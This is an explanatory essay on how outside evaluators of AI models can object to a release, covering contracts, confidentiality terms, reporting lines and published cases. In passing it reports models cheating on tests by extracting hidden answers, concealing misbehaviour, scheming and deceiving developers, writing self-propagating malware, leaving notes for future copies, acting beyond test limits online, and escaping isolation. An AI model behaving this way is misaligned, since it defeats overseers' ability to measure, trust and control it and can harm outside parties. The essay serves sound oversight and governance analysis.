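# How outside testers can object to the release of an AI model

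## Who tests AI models from outside, and what they agree to

Before a company releases a new AI model, its own staff test what the model can do and how easily people could misuse it. The larger developers also let some outsiders test it, usually for days or weeks. These testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful advice on making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also look for bad tendencies, including deception, and for ways around the safeguards. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and the known risks.

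Outside testing of AI models is recent and uneven across companies. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully or get past its safeguards. In a survey included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, the Chinese developer Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no independent test before releasing its most capable model.

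A tester who concludes that a model should not be released has no formal say in the decision. Their options depend a good deal on who they work for and what they signed.

### The kinds of outside tester

Evaluation organisations are independent bodies that measure what models can do and how they behave. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had divided the testing of its model GPT-5.5 among several of them. Apollo Research looked for scheming and for sandbagging, which is underperforming on purpose when the model detects a test. SecureBio measured biological capabilities, Irregular measured hacking ability, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The developer picks these organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in assessing advanced models and for independence,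 which rules out holding equity in the company. Testers also sometimes decide not to take part. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and already had a longer assessment under way with OpenAI.

Most of these organisations can take money from the companies they assess. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. When the Future of Life Institute asked about independence, OpenAI listed only METR and two government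 institutes as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and says that the payments do not depend on their conclusions. These promises cover the fee for the current job but not whether the company will hire the same tester again, which a paid organisation would presumably worry about before objecting to a release.

Some outside testers are individual experts recruited for their knowledge. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff first decide which risks matter most for a given model, then look for suitable people, considering factors such as profession, location and languages. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. In a newer kind of testing, experts assess how much help a model gives rather than attack it. For GPT-5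 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they had devised, using a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. In an earlier survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants to help test its model o3.

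Contract workers have a less direct relationship with the developer. Meta's list of outside testers in the 2026 index includes Scale AI, which tested whether Meta's model resists harmful requests, and Handshake AI, which tested how well it withstands jailbreaks. Both are vendors that recruit people to do piecework on AI models. These workers typically have a contract with the vendor and report to its project manager, and they may not know anyone at the developer they could object to.

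Government institutes are publicly funded. The two that appear most often are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They sometimes see more than private testers do. For GPT-5.5, the UK institute received prototypes of the safeguards and non-public material such as the design of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI says some government testers prefer not to make their full findings public, so an institute could object strongly to a release without the public learning of it.

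Early-access users, the loosest group, are customers and software developers who get a model before launch, mostly to build products on it. Their complaints tend to arrive as product feedback. Ahmad and colleagues list the advantage of early access among the problems of red-teaming, since testers with research or business interests gain a head start on everyone else. Anyone who values that head start has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

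Another arrangement, the embedded assessor, appeared in autumn 2026. Embedded assessors work inside the developer for weeks or months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic has started giving a METR team employee-like access and that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November. OpenAI's terms look much more restrictive than its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

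### One test, from contract to release

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed an unusual amount about the conditions of the work.

METR (2026) states in its report on the model that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars the tester from revealing what the developer treats as confidential. In its description of how it protects such information, METR (2026) says that it sorts everything into six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. A researcher with doubts about such a model can therefore discuss them with very few colleagues.

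OpenAI then gave METR access to the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that it intended to release, and to a version that METR calls "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before it answers, and received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is the first point at which a tester could object, and probably the easiest. A tester who thinks the access is too limited to support any conclusion can tell the company before there are results to argue about. The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

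Then the testing itself. METR's main measure is the time horizon: it sets a model software tasks that take people anything from minutes to many hours, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol the measurement more or less broke down, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the cheating:

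| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR's reasons seem sensible enough, but another tester might have objected that nobody should release a model on such evidence.

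After testing, outside testers send their results to the developer. Individual red-teamers usually fill in a set format. Ahmad and colleagues list its common elements as the prompt and the model's answer, the category of problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Organisations write a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a broader exercise, each company first received a private report and approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. The report to the developer is the most natural place for an objection, since it reaches people who know the model while they can still change something.

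A tester that wants to publish its findings may need the company's approval. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential material, not judging its conclusions, and it says the review changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that readers should not mistake the evaluation for robust oversight. METR is on good terms with OpenAI, takes no fee and has a public reputation, so its experience may not tell us much about how the same review would go for a lone consultant.

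The system card comes out with the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes excerpts from testers' reports or its own summaries of them. It said that it shows testers the summaries beforehand to confirm that they are factually accurate, but that it has the final say over the content. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its equivalent. A tester can use the accuracy check to correct a wrong number, but it is much less clear that a tester could use it to add "we advised against release", because the summary would still be accurate without that sentence.

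The company alone decides whether to release a model. OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence alongside its own. An outside tester's objection counts in that decision only if someone inside the company has raised it with the people deciding.

### Findings and objections

Nearly every part of this process is meant to collect findings, which are testers' observations about a model or its safeguards. An objection, by contrast, is a statement that the company should not release the model, should not release it yet, or should not release it on the evidence it has given.

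Red-teamers working on GPT-4o, for instance, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used the data from this finding to build safeguards and tests against the problem. If a red-teamer had written that OpenAI should hold back the voice feature until those safeguards worked, that would have been an objection. The usual format for reporting findings has no obvious place for one. Testers can come close by rating a risk "high", but that rating covers only the problem and not what the company should do about it.

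The same finding can support opposite conclusions. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and incidents that OpenAI shared showed the model concealing misbehaviour. A tester could object to a release on that basis, but METR found it mildly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour and, in METR's view, would probably catch worse. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since the model could have learned to hide them. A developer that receives only the findings has to guess what the tester concluded from them.

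OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) sets out four steps for red teaming. In the last, staff check whether each example testers found falls under an existing policy, whether it breaks that policy, and whether they need a new one. They then turn good examples into automated tests for later models. This is a sensible way to handle ten thousand prompts. But an objection to a release is about a decision, not an example, so it would fit none of these categories.

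Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI says it recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for those it rejected. This published case comes closer to a proper exchange, but the assessors were advising on the method, and OpenAI does not describe any comparable written answer to advice against a release.

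If a company commits in advance to a danger threshold above which it will hold back a model, then a finding that a model exceeds the threshold has the same effect as an objection, whatever the tester thinks should happen. Ahmad and colleagues, writing about their own company's practice, conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds that outsiders specify, and accountability for the risks it uncovers. METR, however, applied OpenAI's own threshold to GPT-5.6 Sol.

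### The contract terms that OpenAI has published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. These excerpts are the most useful public evidence of what testers sign, though OpenAI selected them and calls them illustrative.

The first excerpt allows the tester, whom the contract calls the "Supplier", to use the results for research, teaching and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. And the tester must submit the text to OpenAI and obtain written approval before any publication or disclosure. Because this last condition covers any disclosure, it applies to a conference talk or an email to a colleague as well as to a paper.

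Under this excerpt, confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, everything those models produce, and any of the tester's own work that came from using them. A model, including any version or snapshot of it, counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. When OpenAI releases a model, this part of the definition therefore stops covering only what the tester learned from the released version. Testers often find the worst behaviour in earlier checkpoints and versions without safeguards, and what they learn from those stays confidential if OpenAI never releases them.

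Read literally, the agreement still requires testers to get written approval once the model is public, because approval is a separate condition with no exception for released models. OpenAI seems to apply a looser rule. It told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish without its approval if they run their evaluations independently on the released model, while results from before the release remain under the NDA. METR likewise understands that it can freely publish whatever depends only on information that is now public. Either way, testers gain this freedom only after the release, which is too late to help them prevent it.

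A second excerpt defines confidential information more broadly. It covers anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester gains access to through the work. It also covers the tester's work product, this time without mentioning whether the model is public. The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential, so a tester who objects to the restrictions may not show them to anyone. The definition excludes information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that testers can show they already had, or that a third party rightfully passed on. The tester must keep everything else strictly confidential and use it only for the job.

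The third excerpt is less strict, but it may not apply to the same people. It refers to a "Researcher", a "Disclosing Party" and a "Receiving Party" where the others have a "Supplier", so it may well come from a different kind of agreement. Under it, confidentiality ends two years after each piece of information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. That exception could cover much of what a developer shows a tester about an unreleased model. Even without it, two years is a long time in this field. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its report on GPT-4o to 7 August 2024. Information that a tester received that day would have stayed confidential until 7 August 2026, six weeks after METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, when an objection to GPT-4o would have had little practical use.

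The same excerpt exempts non-commercial research publications that OpenAI has approved in writing or that rest on a publicly available version of its technology. It also allows disclosure that a law or court order requires, but the tester must then make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment, and let the other side take part in the proceedings. This legal exception helps a tester who receives a subpoena, but not obviously one who wants to approach a regulator unasked. Whistleblower law can matter here, but the Californian and Illinois provisions that the Future of Life Institute summarises protect a "covered employee".

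None of the published excerpts includes a procedure for objecting to a release, names a contact for objections, or requires OpenAI to reply to them. The full agreements may contain more. OpenAI's accompanying post covers access, pay and publication in some detail, but not objections to a release.

### The routes that remain

Without a dedicated procedure for objecting, a tester has to use one meant for another purpose. The least obvious option is the company's internal reporting line. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks people to speak up about serious safety risks, offers anonymous ways to do so and forbids retaliation. OpenAI presents the policy and its anonymous hotline as for employees, but its survey answers on whom the policy protects have widened. In late 2025 it named employees and contractors to the Future of Life Institute (2025); by summer 2026 it had added research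 collaborators, and suppliers and vendors with access to its systems. An evaluation organisation that signs as a "Supplier" might qualify under that wording. OpenAI also answered that reports may go to a board member or a board committee, which lets at least some testers bypass the team that hired them.

| Route | Who can use it | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Contact at the company | Any tester with a direct contact; a vendor's workers may have none | The contact may let the matter drop, and nobody else will know |
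| Company reporting line | Employees; at OpenAI also contractors, research collaborators and suppliers, by its own account | Friction with the client; protection rests largely on the company's promise |
| System card | Testers whose work the developer chooses to include | The developer may print the finding and omit the objection |
| Own publication | Organisations and researchers, with written approval for non-public material | Delay or refusal; breach of contract if they publish regardless |
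| Board | People whom the reporting policy covers, or who can reach a director | Directors may simply pass it back to management |
| Regulator | Anyone, though the state laws above protect employees | Possible breach of the NDA, with uncertain legal cover |
| Press | Anyone | Breach of the NDA, loss of future access, perhaps a lawsuit |

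## The view that testers advise and the company decides

Most of the ways a tester can object to a release go through the company that is about to release the model. Developers broadly defend this arrangement. In their view, outside testers supply evidence and sometimes advice, and the company weighs it with everything else it knows, makes the decision and takes responsibility for the result. The argument is spread across several company documents, most of them OpenAI's.

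### The case for a single decision-maker

Laws on advanced AI put their main duties on developers, not on the people who test models for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets these laws, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with California's law and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing risk for EU purposes. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. One concession requires the main company's directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions.

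An outside tester has none of these duties. If testers could stop a release, they would hold power without having to answer for wrongly blocking a model or wrongly allowing one. If they formally approved a model, the company could also blame them when something went wrong. Leaving the decision to the company alone at least makes it clear who is responsible.

Testers also see only part of the evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are good enough. It considers how capable the model is, the ways severe harm could come about, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. A biologist who has spent a week asking a model about viruses knows a good deal about its capabilities but perhaps very little about the risk from other companies' models. This fits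 the description of outside assessment by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, in which assessors check a developer's safety claims with different methods or add capacity that the developer lacks.

This is a good reason not to treat one tester's opinion as final. But the company decides how much each tester sees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four new embedded assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Still, a company that limits access this tightly is in a weak position to dismiss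 an objection on the grounds that the tester lacked context.

Confidentiality is the reason companies give most often. OpenAI says its non-disclosure agreements make it possible to give testers deeper access, including to a model's chain of thought and to versions with fewer safeguards. Some deception shows up only in the chain of thought, so testers would miss it if the company stopped sharing that reasoning. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could also help someone make one. OpenAI says it reviews testers' texts for factual accuracy as well as for confidential information. Testers who work quickly on an unfamiliar model do make mistakes, and often only the developer can spot them.

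All of this supports some control over what testers publish. It has little bearing on how the company should treat a tester's private objection, because a letter to OpenAI's own board reveals nothing to a terrorist or a competitor.

### The security incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the developers' case for caution about outside access. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly reachable systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had acted on the public internet, beyond the testers' intended limits, during hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access.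 Irregular had misconfigured its test environment, and a model broke into a real website that it had mistaken for part of the exercise.

A company that lends out a powerful model with its safeguards lowered therefore has good reason to set conditions on where and how the tester runs it. The incidents are much weaker evidence about who should be heard on a release. No tester in these incidents leaked a developer's secrets or published anything dangerous. Developers have also had security failures. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped the company's internal isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

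Irregular and the UK institute notified OpenAI of the two testing incidents on 29 July and 3 August respectively, and OpenAI published its account on 4 August. It promised to review its approach to outside testing, including clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents. Those processes are for tests that go wrong, but a company that can create them could presumably create one for testers who think a release is a mistake.

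### Advice that received an answer

The advisory route worked well in the 2025 review of gpt-oss. Because anyone can download gpt-oss, OpenAI could not recall the model after release or monitor how people used it. OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious user could train the model further until it reached "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking, a level at which the company's framework requires strong safeguards. To find out, OpenAI did the harmful training itself.

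Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked for a review instead. Over several weeks it sent the reviewers details of the training and records of what the model did in the tests, and they sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI changed the final training process as a result. It published its responses, including its reasons for declining some recommendations, in its research paper and in the system card. In October of that year METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers do not have to rely on the company's account alone.

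This is close to what defenders of the advisory view would want everywhere. The testers had time and material, the company had to explain itself, and the company kept the decision. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI had asked for the advice, and because it had asked about a method, the reviewers replied with separate recommendations that staff could accept or decline one by one. Accepting one might mean running another experiment, but it did not mean abandoning the launch. A tester who writes "do not release this model" makes a single recommendation, which the company can accept only by giving up the launch.

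### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or inside the company, according to the system card Anthropic published that May. Anthropic had asked Apollo to test the model for strategic deception, meaning deception that serves some goal of the model's. Apollo found that the early version schemed and deceived at high rates when deception was useful to it, and that it undermined its developers' intentions more actively than earlier models. In some tests it tried to write self-propagating malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against deployment even though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

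Anthropic did not dispute the finding, and its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions. It linked the problem to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business customer uses to set up a model. Anthropic trained the model further to reduce this, judged the problem largely solved, and released a later version.

This case supports the advisory view fairly well. Apollo's advice reached people who could act on it, they changed the model, and Anthropic published a sentence that it must have known would make headlines. Timing helped a great deal, because Apollo had tested an early version and Anthropic still had a chance to fix the fault before launch.

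The weak point is the last step, the claim that the objection no longer applied. The system card gives Apollo's results for the early version but not for the version that Anthropic released, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests. Those tests may well have been right, and the company knew more about the changes than Apollo did. But a tester's advice against one version tends to lapse when the developer produces the next one, and under the advisory view the developer alone decides whether the new version is different enough. The obvious check would have been a second round of tests by Apollo.

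Anthropic already agreed with Apollo about the early version, so we cannot tell from this case what the company would have done if its own staff had found the model acceptable.

### OpenAI's principles for outside assessors

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI set out what it wants from outside assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run. The principles give a developer time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, and allow it to request the redaction of confidential material. OpenAI also wrote that assessors should have enough access to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions about whether its safeguards work.

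The document defines a safety claim as a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It has to state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the risk that remains.

In the first of the four areas, independent assessors review safety cases, from training to public release. OpenAI wants them to ask whether the evidence is sound, whether the team kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded the model for deception or for evading restrictions. It expects to divide this work among several assessors by expertise. In the second area, assessors test the safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work, which OpenAI calls grey box access. They check, for instance, whether the safeguards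 withstand jailbreaks.

The work on safety cases could change the position of testers more than any of the rules on publication. Testers who look for dangerous behaviour report what they find, while those who assess a safety case have to judge whether the company's argument succeeds. If they judge that it fails, they are already objecting to the model's release on the stated evidence. OpenAI has in effect invited objections of this kind. Dividing each case among specialists may weaken these objections, since an assessor who checks one part can object only to that part.

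The embedded assessments that began in November are a first trial, though they concern training and internal use more than public release. The four assessors differ in whom they work for. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its results to improve safety. This role is purely advisory, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists "oversight and dispute resolution" among the pilot's protocols, which goes further than the company's published contract excerpts.

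### Whether findings must reach the release review

Testers' advice is useful only if it reaches the people who decide. OpenAI described its current reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment (when staff use the model for real work) and external deployment (when customers get it). According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testing before external deployment.

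Outside tests therefore have a place in the process, but the news site's detailed account of the post mentions no rule that their results must go to the reviewers. OpenAI's two frameworks are more explicit, though mostly about what the company may do.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, every model that it covers goes through automated tests before release. Staff compile the results, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. Outside evaluations belong to a further stage of "deep dives", which the group can request if it wants more evidence. The group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, and any opinion they give will form part of the analysis that the group receives. This is the closest either document comes to a guarantee, but it covers only opinions that the group has asked for. It does not clearly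 cover a tester who was hired to measure hacking ability and ends up opposing the release.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser. OpenAI "may" seek outside input to help the group assess a proposed release. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it writes a justification that draws on recommendations from the group and from external experts "as available and appropriate". In a statement reproduced in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that results from outside assessors inform its model reviews.

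The results probably reach the Safety Advisory Group in most cases, since OpenAI commissions the tests and reports on many of them in its system cards. A tester's objection could more easily be left out, because someone has to condense a long technical report for busy reviewers, and no published rule requires that person to include the tester's view on whether OpenAI should release the model. Even when an objection reaches the group, the group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

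The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to documenting the reports that go to the group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Outside testers have no such right, although they could read the summary under the confidentiality agreements they have already signed.

### The reporting lines

A tester who suspects that an objection has stalled can try the company's internal reporting line. OpenAI said in a survey that suppliers may use its line, and the January 2026 version of its policy supports this, since it applies to "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". It is less clear whether the policy covers an evaluation organisation that works without a fee and under another kind of agreement. In the EU, the policy extends its protections to contractors, subcontractors and suppliers where whistleblower law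 requires it.

The subject matter also fits, since OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include inadequate protection against known risks, breaches of the *Preparedness Framework*, and gaps in red-teaming or in the launch process. The anonymous channel, the Integrity Line, lets staff reply without learning who wrote. It may still give an outside tester little anonymity. If only four people outside the company have used an unreleased model, the content of the complaint will narrow down who wrote it.

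Contract workers face an extra step because OpenAI asks members of its "extended workforce" to report to their primary employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A red-teamer hired through a vendor might read this as an instruction to take doubts about a model to a project manager, who has an interest in keeping OpenAI as a client and may know nothing about the model.

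OpenAI's policy sets deadlines for responding to reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, but not to safety concerns. Someone who reports misconduct can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. Even 30 days would be too long for someone who objects to a release a week before launch. OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It then tells the person that the review has ended, but the policy does not promise reasons.

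OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its whistleblowing policy in full. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that it was the only one of the seven companies it graded to have done so. An outside tester at Google DeepMind or Meta could not then look up whether the company's reporting line was open to them. Anthropic had published a narrower promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks. Staff could anonymously report breaches of those rules to the officer in charge of them, with protection from retaliation. An outside tester who thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model without breaking its rules would have had trouble using this promise, because it was made to staff and covered only breaches.

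### When the company is unwilling

In both of the successful cases, the company wanted the advice. OpenAI had designed the gpt-oss review around the recommendations it hoped to receive, and Anthropic had already seen in its own tests what Apollo reported. A company that disagrees with its testers, or is in a hurry, can follow every published rule described here and still give an objection very little attention. Defenders of the advisory view can reply that the company's willingness matters most, because an unwilling company will evade most procedures. That is probably true of a company acting in bad faith, but it is less convincing for a well-meaning company with a launch date, where an objection can be lost simply because nobody was responsible for passing it on.

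If a tester advises against a release and the model comes out with a system card that does not mention the advice, the tester cannot tell what happened without an answer from the company. The tester's contact may never have forwarded the advice. The Safety Advisory Group may have discussed it and rejected it for good reasons, or the company may have fixed the fault in a later version that the tester never saw. A sensible tester would try another route in the first case, argue the point in the second, and let the matter rest in the third.

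OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty without giving up any authority by telling the tester in writing which body considered the objection and why that body disagreed. It did much the same for the recommendations on gpt-oss.

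## The view that testers must be free to publish their disagreement

If a company does not answer a tester's objection, the tester has few other options inside the company. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research therefore want the right to publish their conclusions, because publishing depends less on the company's goodwill than objecting internally does. On this view, testers do not need a vote on the release as long as the company cannot suppress their conclusions.

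### Why publication might make up for having no vote

METR says it publishes its research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. If a well-informed outsider tells only the company that releasing a model would be a mistake, and the company releases it anyway, customers and the legislators who might regulate the company never learn of the objection.

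The prospect of publication can also change what a company does beforehand. Managers who expect a critical review have a reason to fix the weak points first, and a safety team can point to the review when it argues with colleagues who want to launch. If this works, the tester may have little to criticise, which makes the benefit hard to measure.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In October 2026 it wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the material to outside evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

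The company and the evaluators therefore roughly agree that the company may withhold confidential information and the evaluators may publish their conclusions. But readers who can't see the evidence will be persuaded only if they already trust the evaluator.

### METR's terms

METR set out its principles in an October 2026 statement on its approach to working with AI companies, and applied them in a study of Anthropic that it published three weeks later. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the text, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed.

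If a company removes the only evidence for an alarming finding, a tester under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement might have to drop the finding or publish it with no visible support. Under METR's terms, the tester can publish it and say that the company has withheld the supporting evidence. Readers then know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters.

METR was already doing some of this in 2025, when staff member Lucas Sato listed in an online comment what METR had redacted from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5. The list included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

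METR does not certify that a model or a company is safe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the clearest reasons for this caution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass such tests during training. An accountant can sign off a set of accounts because accounting has rules, and a similar signature from METR would suggest that AI safety has them too.

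Cotra proposes making the evidence public, arguing that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This goes further than METR's terms, which protect its conclusions but let the company withhold much of the evidence.

### A review that rejected the argument and accepted the conclusion

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models. In one section, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that section using some non-public material, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

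Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small, its questions were coarse and it framed them poorly. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic for counting one missing response as a negative one when summarising the results, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous.

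METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. If Anthropic had controlled the text, it could have written only "METR agrees with our conclusion", which would have been accurate but misleading because it left out METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence.

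This case also exposes a problem with using publication to influence a release. METR was reassured partly because people had been using the model for some months without any report of it automating a key field, and no tester can have that evidence before launch. Judging by its own account, METR would probably have objected if its review had rested only on Anthropic's February evidence.

METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as first received and one written with Anthropic's planned corrections in mind. It advised readers to use the original. This seems a good practice, since a company can otherwise make criticism look mistaken by quietly correcting the report afterward. The planned corrections are also modest evidence that a critical review can get a company to change at least its documentation.

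However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. The review notes that the report relied substantially on this evidence, which included internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic.

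### Four companies with no right to approve the report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR also published in May 2026, tested the same freedom on a larger scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' attempts to stop them.

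Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the report. METR notified the companies by sending them a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits for accuracy and to add information. It called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But the change did not apply to all of METR's work, and when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI the following month, it again needed the company's approval for its text.

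METR was frank about the weaknesses of the exercise. A company that disliked how it was going could easily leave, without any public notice, at any point before approving the use of its information. The report covers four companies, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail was removed without a note.

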